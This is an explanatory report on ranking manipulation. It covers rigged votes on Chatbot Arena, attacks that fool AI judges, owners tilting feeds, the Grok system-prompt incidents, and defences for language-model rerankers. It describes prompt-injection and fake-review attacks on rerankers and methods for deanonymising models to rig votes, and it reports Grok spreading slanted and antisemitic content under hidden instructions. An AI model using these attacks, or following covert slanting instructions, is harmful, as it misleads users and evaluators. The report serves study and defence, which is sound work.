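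The leaderboard keeps its models anonymous to prevent manipulation, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this anonymity is easy to break. Asking a model who it is usually works, but the leaderboard discards votes if a name appears in the answers. So the researchers collected each model's answers to chosen prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With the best prompts, the classifier recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

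They then simulated an attack on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it appeared and otherwise abstained.

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts the attacker must enter |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the site picks the two models largely at random, and any one of them seldom appears.

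Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided this waste by voting on the other pairs too. All the scores depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can help the target. A vote against the model ranked just above the target lowers that model's score. A vote for a model that the target often beats makes the target's past wins count for more.

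With 20,000 new votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only for the target. These simulations assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where a classifier had to identify them, the more effective version of the method gained about five places.

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added two methods that do not require the attacker to identify any model. They tested both on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

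An attacker can raise a target model's rank by asking questions that suit it and then voting honestly. Adding up to 10,000 comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. A developer can also enter copies of a model that loses to the target but beats its rivals. Ten copies lifted one model from 19th to 4th. The two methods together raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models gained more than ten places.

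The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. In this dataset, gains of two or three places took under 2,000 manipulated votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same gain there might take up to about 100,000.

Nobody tried these attacks on the live site. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings in this way.

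Even without an attack, which model ranks first can depend on very few votes, so first place can mean very little. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. With AI judges instead of people, it took nine of 49,938. An outsider can't delete votes, so these results don't show how easy an attack would be.

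### Making rigged votes expensive

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

With no defences, the attacker needs one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the attack costs about $440, the price of the classifier. The site can make accounts and actions more expensive by requiring a login, limiting how much each account can do, or adding a CAPTCHA. It can also ignore repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20. The 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. But a developer that hides a recognisable pattern in its own model's answers would not need the classifier.

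When Huang and colleagues studied Arena, it already had bot detection and usage limits, and was adding logins and another bot check. According to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025), Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so that anyone can audit the results. But an attacker can use the same data to plan which votes to cast.

A site can look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking when voting on models that don't matter to the attack. The site could publish slightly altered scores and watch for accounts that follow them, but this would mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record. Under the strictest setting, their attack still moved a model up six or seven places.

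None of this stops someone who asks skewed questions and votes honestly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many similar questions in Hungarian would count as one group. They also tested a defense against copied models, a formula that gives less weight to wins by weak models. It cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

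*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many bad votes a ranking can withstand. If one model leads another by 101 votes, the lead survives 100 forged votes but only 50 flipped ones, because a flipped vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the rival. Publishing this number beside each ranking would show readers which leads were fragile, though it would not prevent rigging.

### Protecting the judge

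Developers of AI judges designed many of their safeguards to correct unintentional errors. One is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This reduces the effect of position bias, but it is much weaker against a deliberate attack such as Zheng and colleagues' constant reply, which they built to win from either position.

Giving the judge the correct answer is not enough either, since every judge that Zhao and colleagues tested already had it. It often helped to leave out the question, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate of wrong approvals from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. A judge also often needs to see such questions to assess the answers.

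Asking the same judge several times does not reliably reduce wrong approvals. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, wrong approvals fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Different judges could help more if they make different mistakes. A developer could accept a response only when both o1 and Claude 4 approve it. On competition mathematics, o1 wrongly approved 0.4% of empty responses and Claude 4 wrongly approved 28.2%, so the two together could approve at most 0.4%. On primary-school arithmetic, the limit would be Claude 4's 4.7%. But the pair would also reject every correct response that either judge wrongly rejected, and an attacker could tune a response to fool both judges at once.

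Audits of training labels can catch careless or dishonest labellers when one answer is clearly better. They are much less useful in the brand example, where the answers are equally good and no single label is wrong. A total of 55 out of 100 in the brand's favour is not suspicious either, because honest labellers choosing at random would favour the brand at least that often about 18% of the time. The same 55% share across 10,000 comparisons would be almost impossible by chance, so an auditor should combine as many labels as possible and check them by labeller and supplier.

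The auditor can also test the finished reward model with pairs of answers that are identical except for the brand name. A consistent gap in the scores would reveal the bias, whether it came from flipped labels or added comparisons. But the auditor has to guess which brand to test.

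## Owners and insiders who tilt their own systems

A platform's owner, or an engineer who works there, can put a post at the top of everyone's feed by changing a number in the ranking code. They don't need fake accounts, hidden text or rigged votes. Login checks, spam filters and guard models won't stop them, because those defences keep out people who have no right to change the ranking. The change is still subversion if they hide it from users and it contradicts what the company tells the public about its system.

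An employee can make the same changes to a system as its owner, but without the owner's approval. The two cases look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. A company can make unauthorized changes much harder by requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping a log of who made it. Neither rule restrains an owner, who can order the second person to approve a change and can decide who reads the log. An owner who is caught also has a reason to blame an employee, and outsiders can seldom check whether the accusation is true.

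### Four levers

Changing the ranking weights is the least conspicuous way to tilt a platform, because platforms change them all the time for ordinary reasons. Twitter updated its published file of weights once soon after releasing it in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A new weight can favour one side without naming anyone. For example, if one party's supporters mostly reply to posts and the other's mostly click "like", a higher weight for replies raises the ranking of posts the first group responds to.

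A boost for a named account multiplies the score of everything that account posts. This is the most direct method and the most incriminating, because anyone who reads the code can see whom it favours.

The owner of an AI assistant can quickly change its behaviour, without retraining, by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

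Training data takes longer to change, and its effects are harder to trace to a decision because they don't appear in any line of code. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X and the AI company xAI, asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

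### How a small multiplier reorders a feed

Suppose a ranking model has scored three posts for one user: a newspaper report that criticises the platform's owner, a football clip, and a post by the owner. The owner could multiply his own post's score by 1.25 or the newspaper report's by 0.8.

| Post | Normal score | Owner's post × 1.25 | Newspaper's post × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | 0.60 (1st) | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.48 (3rd) |
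| Football clip | 0.54 (2nd) | 0.54 (3rd) | 0.54 (1st) |
| Owner's post | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.625 (1st) | 0.50 (2nd) |

Either change puts the owner's post above the newspaper's. A post overtakes a higher-scoring one once its multiplier exceeds the ratio of the higher score to the lower, which here is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2.

For a user who cares little about the owner, his post might score only 0.30. The boost would raise that to 0.375 and leave it in third place. A small multiplier therefore changes only feeds where the post was already near the top, and many users would notice nothing. A multiplier of 1,000 would lift even a post scoring 0.001 to 1.0, above everything else in the table, and users would soon start asking why they kept seeing the owner's posts.

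### Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in public on X, where users tag it to ask whether a post is true. In February 2025, users who looked at its displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed the change on an employee, previously at OpenAI, who made it "because they thought it would help". Czopek reports that Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

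On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a dog show. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

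Critics noticed that the unauthorised message matched the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, who often posts about violence against white South Africans. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concluded that somebody had written the response into the system, because chatbots normally vary their answers and Grok kept making nearly identical points. Her evidence supports xAI's statement that a person intervened, but only xAI has the records that could show who it was or whether anyone more senior knew.

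In early July 2025, xAI made another change, this time as company policy, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI temporarily took it offline.

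Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. xAI later said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The experts Czopek interviewed thought that Grok's instructions and its training on X posts had both probably contributed. These explanations could all be true. If xAI's is, Grok was following instructions that were not in the system prompt xAI had published.

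The New York Times tested how far the policy had moved Grok. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under successive versions of the system prompt, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

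Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. WUSF (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. On the same questions, this version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. However, the comparison does not settle what "neutral" should mean, and 41 questions cover only a small part of what people ask.

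xAI's policy is less clearly subversion than the February instruction, which nobody had announced. Musk complained about Grok in public, and since May 2025 anyone has been able to read its prompts on GitHub, a website for software developers. But most people who ask Grok to check a post will never look there, and they may well rely on xAI's description of Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

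### Musk's own reach on X

In February 2023, Elon Musk's post about the Super Bowl got less attention than one by President Joe Biden. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk then had engineers change Twitter's algorithm, and that the new code multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee.

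Musk also said that his likes and views over the previous six months disproved the story, though he acknowledged a brief bug. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), Platformer reported that engineers later reduced the boost but did not remove it. This is the best-supported report of a boost for a named account, with evidence from documents and several insiders, but outsiders have not seen the code.

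The evidence for a second boost, in 2024, is statistical. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with posts by Musk and by other prominent political accounts between January and October. They found a sudden shift in engagement around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump for president.

| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
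| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.52 times |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.24 times |

The last column divides the growth factor for Musk's posts by the factor for the others, so for views it is 2.38 / 1.57. If views of his posts had grown only as fast as views of the others, they would have been about a third lower.

Either a boost or the news would explain this. Shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump, Musk endorsed him and then became one of the most prominent figures in the campaign. People may have wanted to read Musk's posts more than those of Bernie Sanders or Tucker Carlson. A ranker that rewards predicted engagement would have amplified that interest without any instruction to favour him.

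Graham and Andrejevic also compared 56,184 posts from five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts, and found weaker evidence of a political tilt. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that Republican accounts gained views, but that reposts showed no significant partisan difference. Some posts may have been missing because X had restricted researchers' access to its data. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher, told Iyer that the pattern was compelling but that the data were not enough to show whether it was intentional. X did not reply to a request for comment before Graham and Andrejevic published.

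The New York Times found three influencers whose average daily views on X dropped after they quarrelled with Musk (described in FlowingData, 2025). The cause is unknown. Musk could have ordered the drop, or his admirers could have caused it by muting and blocking the influencers, since mutes and blocks both lead X's ranker to show a post less.

### Google Shopping

The European Commission reached a much clearer finding about Google's treatment of rival shopping sites, because it could compel the company to hand over evidence. Google ran a service that compared prices across shops. In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing that service prominently at the top of its search results while demoting competitors. Google's demotion algorithms did not apply to its own service, so Google used both methods from the three-post example at once.

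The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. After demotions, traffic to some rivals fell suddenly by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany.

Google argued that it had designed its results to help shoppers, and that the Commission had overlooked competition from Amazon and eBay. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. The judgment concerns abuse of a dominant position, not deception, so a small search engine that secretly favoured its own shop might mislead users just as much without breaking the same law. The Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law, bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, so regulators no longer have to prove an abuse in each case.

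### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertising gives the owner of an assistant a new reason to tilt its answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. On 24 August it added 31 European countries, bringing the total to 40, according to Antena 3's *Ultimele zile fără reclame pe ChatGPT* (2026). Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the advertisements.

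Advertisements in ChatGPT appear below the answer under the label "Sponsored", and OpenAI says that they do not influence the answer. According to Mondaq's *Advertising In ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matches them to the subject of the conversation, so someone asking how to train for a first 10-kilometre race might see running shoes. Disclosed advertisements like these are not subversion, but it would be subversion if an advertiser paid to move its shoes up in the answer itself.

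A "Sponsored" label on chatbot advertising may not be clear enough. According to Mondaq, British advertising guidance advises companies against the word because it is ambiguous. People may also assume that a chatbot has gathered everything on the screen independently. The EU's AI Act bans deliberately manipulative techniques that can cause significant harm, but by August 2026 neither regulators nor courts had fully tested how such rules apply to advertising in chatbots.

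OpenAI is still revising its advertising rules. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes between March and August. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements.

Researchers would need a different test to find out whether payments affect the answers. They could ask the same shopping questions every day and see whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often after the brand starts advertising. They would need to compare it with similar brands that did not advertise, because a company that advertises may also be getting more press coverage, which ChatGPT can find in a search.

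### How much a tilted feed changes opinions

Two field experiments on X measured how much the order of a feed can affect its readers. In one, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking themselves. *Science* published the results in 2025.

In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans and had them install a browser extension. It intercepted each person's feed and used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the software spent a week moving such posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

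Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The study also didn't test how long the effect lasted after the week ended.

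Nearly three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes also didn't significantly affect how long people spent on the site or how often they liked and reposted. An owner could therefore make a similar change without prompting many complaints or losing much business.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested changes to feed ranking for benign purposes, assigning consenting users to a normal feed or one of five alternative rankers, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. A platform that quietly adopted one of these rankers while promising users the most relevant posts would still be tilting its feed, even if its intentions were good.

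*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment on X, which studied the platform's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions:

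- 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- 40.9% had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%.
- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime.

Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The ranked feed had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other one. The shift seems to have been mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to confirm this.

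Turning the ranking off did not reverse the shift. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one held much the same opinions as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from turning ranking off. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

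Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. Neither difference shows that anybody at X intended to help conservatives. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company, and a system that maximises engagement could do this even if nobody designed it to. The experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. X has since replaced its ranking model.

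Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of what a deliberate tilt can do, while Gauthier and colleagues' is better evidence of what X's ranking did in 2023. Both experiments found changes that would be hard to notice in any one person. Shifts of a few percentage points across millions of users could still matter in a close election, although neither experiment measured votes.

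### Test accounts and donated feeds

Outsiders can study a ranking without the owner's help by creating test accounts and recording what those accounts are shown. This can reveal a great deal on X, where about half of the posts in users' timelines come from accounts they do not follow, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024).

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes automated accounts that browse both the ranked and the chronological feeds on X. The researchers then calculate how much more often a given kind of content appears in the ranked feed. For example, if 12% of posts in the ranked feed are toxic, compared with 10% in the chronological feed, the ranking has amplified toxic posts by 20%.

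Because each account reads both feeds, differences between accounts cannot distort the comparison. But what an account does in one feed can change what X shows it in the other. Test accounts also don't behave quite like people, and a platform that recognised them could show them a cleaner feed. Even a perfect comparison would reveal only the outcome of the ranking, so researchers could not tell whether a 20% amplification of toxic posts came from a secret boost or from users who like such posts.

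Donated data comes from real people. Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra money to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 784 did so at the start. The saved posts showed that the ranking had demoted news organisations. But people who agree to share their feeds may not be typical, and a sample of a few hundred could easily miss a boost that affected only one city or a small group of users.

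### Published code and instructions

Published code can directly show a boost for a named account, but only if the company publishes the part that contains it. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes Twitter's 2023 release as a heavily redacted and incomplete part of the system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised in January 2026 to publish new code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Experts quoted by Leibniz-HBI thought the live system probably used a specialised model instead of the published one.

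The newer code also gives readers less to inspect. According to the helloai newsletter *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the 2023 version had hundreds of hand-written features, whereas the May 2026 release is mostly a single model. A preference the model learned in training does not appear as a line of code that someone can read and object to.

Published instructions for an assistant are easier to test, because anyone with access to the model can ask it the same questions under the old and new instructions, as the New York Times did with Grok. This method misses changes made through training. It also misses any instructions the company does not publish, as xAI's explanation of the July 2025 incident shows.

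### Cryptographic proof

With published code alone, users have to trust that the company is running what it published. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could remove the need for that trust. In 2023, Daniel Kang and other computer scientists proposed using such proofs for Twitter's ranking model. They would work roughly like this:

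1. The company publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. The company runs the model on a user's candidate posts and produces a proof that the scores came from that exact model.
3. The user or an auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint. If the company secretly used other weights, the check fails.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so proving every feed would be very expensive. Spot checks would cost much less. Suppose the company tampers with 1% of feeds, and an auditor demands proofs for 300 feeds chosen at random after the company has served them. The chance of catching at least one is:

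1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The company would have to commit to the scores before it knew which feeds the auditor would choose. Otherwise it could recalculate any suspicious scores honestly.

A valid proof shows only that the company ran the model it committed to, even if that model favours the owner. The company could also remove a critic's posts before the model scored them, or multiply the scores afterwards, unless the proof covered those steps too. Auditors would still need to inspect the model and test its behaviour.

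### What the EU has enforced

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, gives researchers a right to obtain data that companies might prefer to withhold. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data and for shortcomings in its public database of advertisements.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these problems. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that X will give eligible researchers free and timely access and stop forbidding them to collect public data automatically. X has six months to make the changes and up to six more to submit an independent audit, so the results may not arrive until mid-2027. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* (2026)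 reports that the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the overall plan insufficient.

Better access to public data would let researchers repeat the 2024 analysis of Musk's reach with a complete set of posts, but they still could not see the scores used to rank each feed. Under a separate procedure in the Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request such internal data to study risks to society.

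In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos, for example about depression or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok says the findings are inaccurate and misrepresent how its platform works. The Commission objects that the feed keeps serving more of whatever a user watches, but does not allege that TikTok secretly promoted videos of its own choosing.

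## Defences for systems that rank text from strangers

Operators have to rank text written by strangers, some of whom want to manipulate the ranking. An operator can screen each document before the ranking model reads it, stop the model from following instructions in the text, change how the model compares documents, or limit how much any one source can affect the answer. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attackers who did not try to get around them, so most published results are best-case figures.

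### Screening documents before ranking

A guard is a separate model that reads each listing and flags any that seem to contain an attack. In their May 2026 study, Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made guards: Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They also further trained Prompt Guard, the smallest of the three, on attacked and clean listings from 104 shopping queries.

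They scored the guards with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged listings that really were attacked, and recall is the share of attacked listings that the guard flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard can't get a high score by flagging everything. If half the listings are attacked, a guard that flags every listing has 100% recall but 50% precision, and its F1 is only 67%.

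The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on equal numbers of attacked and clean listings.

| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard | Tuned Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding instruction | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| CORE, reasoning | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| CORE, fake review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| Refined text (Pfrommer and colleagues) | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
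| Optimised string (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

All three ready-made guards missed nearly all of CORE's reasoning text and fake reviews, the two attacks most likely to survive a full search. Prompt Guard scans for signs of injected commands, which a fake review doesn't have to contain.

The tuned guard's F1 averaged 96.9% across seven attacks. Yin and colleagues then ran it on the ten listings that the reranker returned for each query, of which about one in ten was attacked. Its average F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the listings it flagged were clean. The researchers attribute this to the mix of listings, which now had about nine clean listings for every attacked one and so gave the guard more chances to flag a clean listing by mistake.

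On a real shopping site, attacked listings are probably much rarer than one in ten. Suppose a guard catches 97% of attacked listings and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. It screens a million listings, and one in 1,000 is attacked:

attacked listings flagged: 1,000 × 0.97 = 970

clean listings flagged: 999,000 × 0.03 = 29,970

Among a million listings, the guard would correctly flag 970 attacked listings and wrongly flag about 30,000 clean ones, or about 31 clean listings for each attacked one. Recall is still 97%, but precision is 3% and F1 is 6%. For half of its flags to be right, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of clean listings. A shop can't remove 30,000 clean listings to get rid of 970 attacked ones, but it could check the flagged listings more slowly and carefully, because the guard would have reduced the number to check from a million to about 31,000.

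The tuned guard's training data also included all seven attacks. The test used different queries and products but no new kind of attack, so it doesn't show how well the guard would work against a new method or a seller who keeps revising her listing until it passes.

### Looking for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) screens for persuasion instead of commands. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If any device scores at least 0.8, the system flags the listing and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. It records which device caused the flag, so a seller can see the reason and object.

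The system caught 89.6% of CORE's reasoning attacks and 96.2% of its fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. On web pages, it caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the fake reviews. If one text in 1,000 were attacked, the system would flag about 13 clean texts for every attacked text it caught.

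The system also misses text that promotes a product without arguing for it. Listing every imaginable use for a product improved its rank in 17.5% of tests, and the system caught under 1% of those listings. It missed made-up statistics 97% of the time. Three of the four authors had also helped develop CORE, and a single model wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them. Attacks by strangers using other models may be harder to recognise.

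A much cruder check, based on text length, did nearly as well. CORE's attacks are long, and flagging every text over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the review attacks, while wrongly flagging 1.1% of clean texts. An attacker can avoid this check by writing shorter texts, but Yu and colleagues found that shortened attacks reached the top three in under 20% of cases, compared with 51% at full length.

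Cutting every listing to 500 characters takes no extra model calls, and in a smaller test it blocked 104 of 105 otherwise successful attacks, as many as SCI-Defense. But it pushed 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Having a model rewrite every listing in neutral language pushed out 4.0%. A shop that announced its length limit in advance would probably harm honest listings less, because sellers could choose which details to keep.

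### Separating instructions from data

An operator can also try to make the model treat a listing purely as information. One way is to mark the text, for example by putting special symbols around each listing and telling the model never to follow commands between them. Another is to train the model on examples in which a document contains a command and the correct response ignores it. Marking takes little effort and can be used with any model, while training requires access to the model's weights or help from its developer.

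These methods often do very well in their designers' own tests, which mostly use a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and look for text that gets through. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that judging a defence by a weak attack is a common pitfall in AI security, because stronger attacks have overturned many earlier claims.

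In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), including defences based on marking and on training. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. They did not test product rankers, and a seller who gets only a few attempts might do worse. But the results are a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a test in which the attacker did not adapt.

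Even perfect separation of instructions from data would stop only commands, so fake reviews would still get through. It would also do little against "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the software would treat the company's request as the user's own.

Warning the model does little against persuasive text either. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) used seven GEO methods to rewrite web pages without changing their facts, and counted an attack as successful if the answer relied on the rewritten page. A fixed instruction to be wary of manipulated sources lowered the average success rate only from 50.3% to 47.0%. It helped more with GPT-5.5, where the rate fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, but that model also used ordinary pages less.

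### Changing how the model compares documents

Many attacks on rerankers work because the model reads several listings together. An operator can instead have the model score each listing alone and then sort the scores, which researchers call pointwise ranking. The order of the listings then no longer matters, and a fake review in a seller's listing can't lower the score of a rival suitcase it disparages. The seller can still use her listing to argue for a higher score for her own suitcase or to demand one.

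Yin and colleagues left pointwise ranking out of their February study because the attacks they tested target comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much protection pointwise ranking gives. They also note that pointwise methods can be hard to use with commercial models, because they often rely on the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, which its makers may not reveal.

Scoring each listing separately may make the ranking worse, because the model can't compare similar products. The May study measured ranking quality with nDCG@5, the same measure as nDCG@10 but for the first five results. When a language model compared ten listings at once, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.68 with keyword retrieval and from 0.68 to 0.72 with dense retrieval. An operator who gave up comparisons could always use the retriever's own order, so the score need not fall by more than 0.07 or 0.04,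 respectively.

Shuffling the listings is a milder change. In the same study, a listing with an overriding instruction reached the reranker's top three in 66% of cases when the model read it tenth, but only 31% when the model read it sixth. Random order would average out such differences and prevent anyone from choosing a favourable position, which would stop the attack that Zhang, Cheng and Chen carried out by reordering a list. The instruction itself would still sometimes work. Ranking the list in several random orders and averaging the results is more reliable than shuffling it once, but five orders take five times as much computation.

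An operator can also choose a model that is less likely to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, but neither of the Flan-T5 models tested could rank a whole list at once.

### Training the reranker against rewritten pages

Li and colleagues instead trained a small addition to an existing reranker, using only 36 examples. Each example contained an original page, a rewritten version of it and another ordinary page on the same subject. The training looks at how much it has changed each page's share of the reranker's preference:

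adjustment = ln(new share / old share)

The original's adjustment is 0.69 if training doubles its share, and the rewrite's is −0.69 if training halves its share. The training is designed to make the gap between these adjustments as large as possible, along with the gap between the rewrite and the other ordinary page. It is also designed to adjust the two ordinary pages equally, so that their relative order stays the same.

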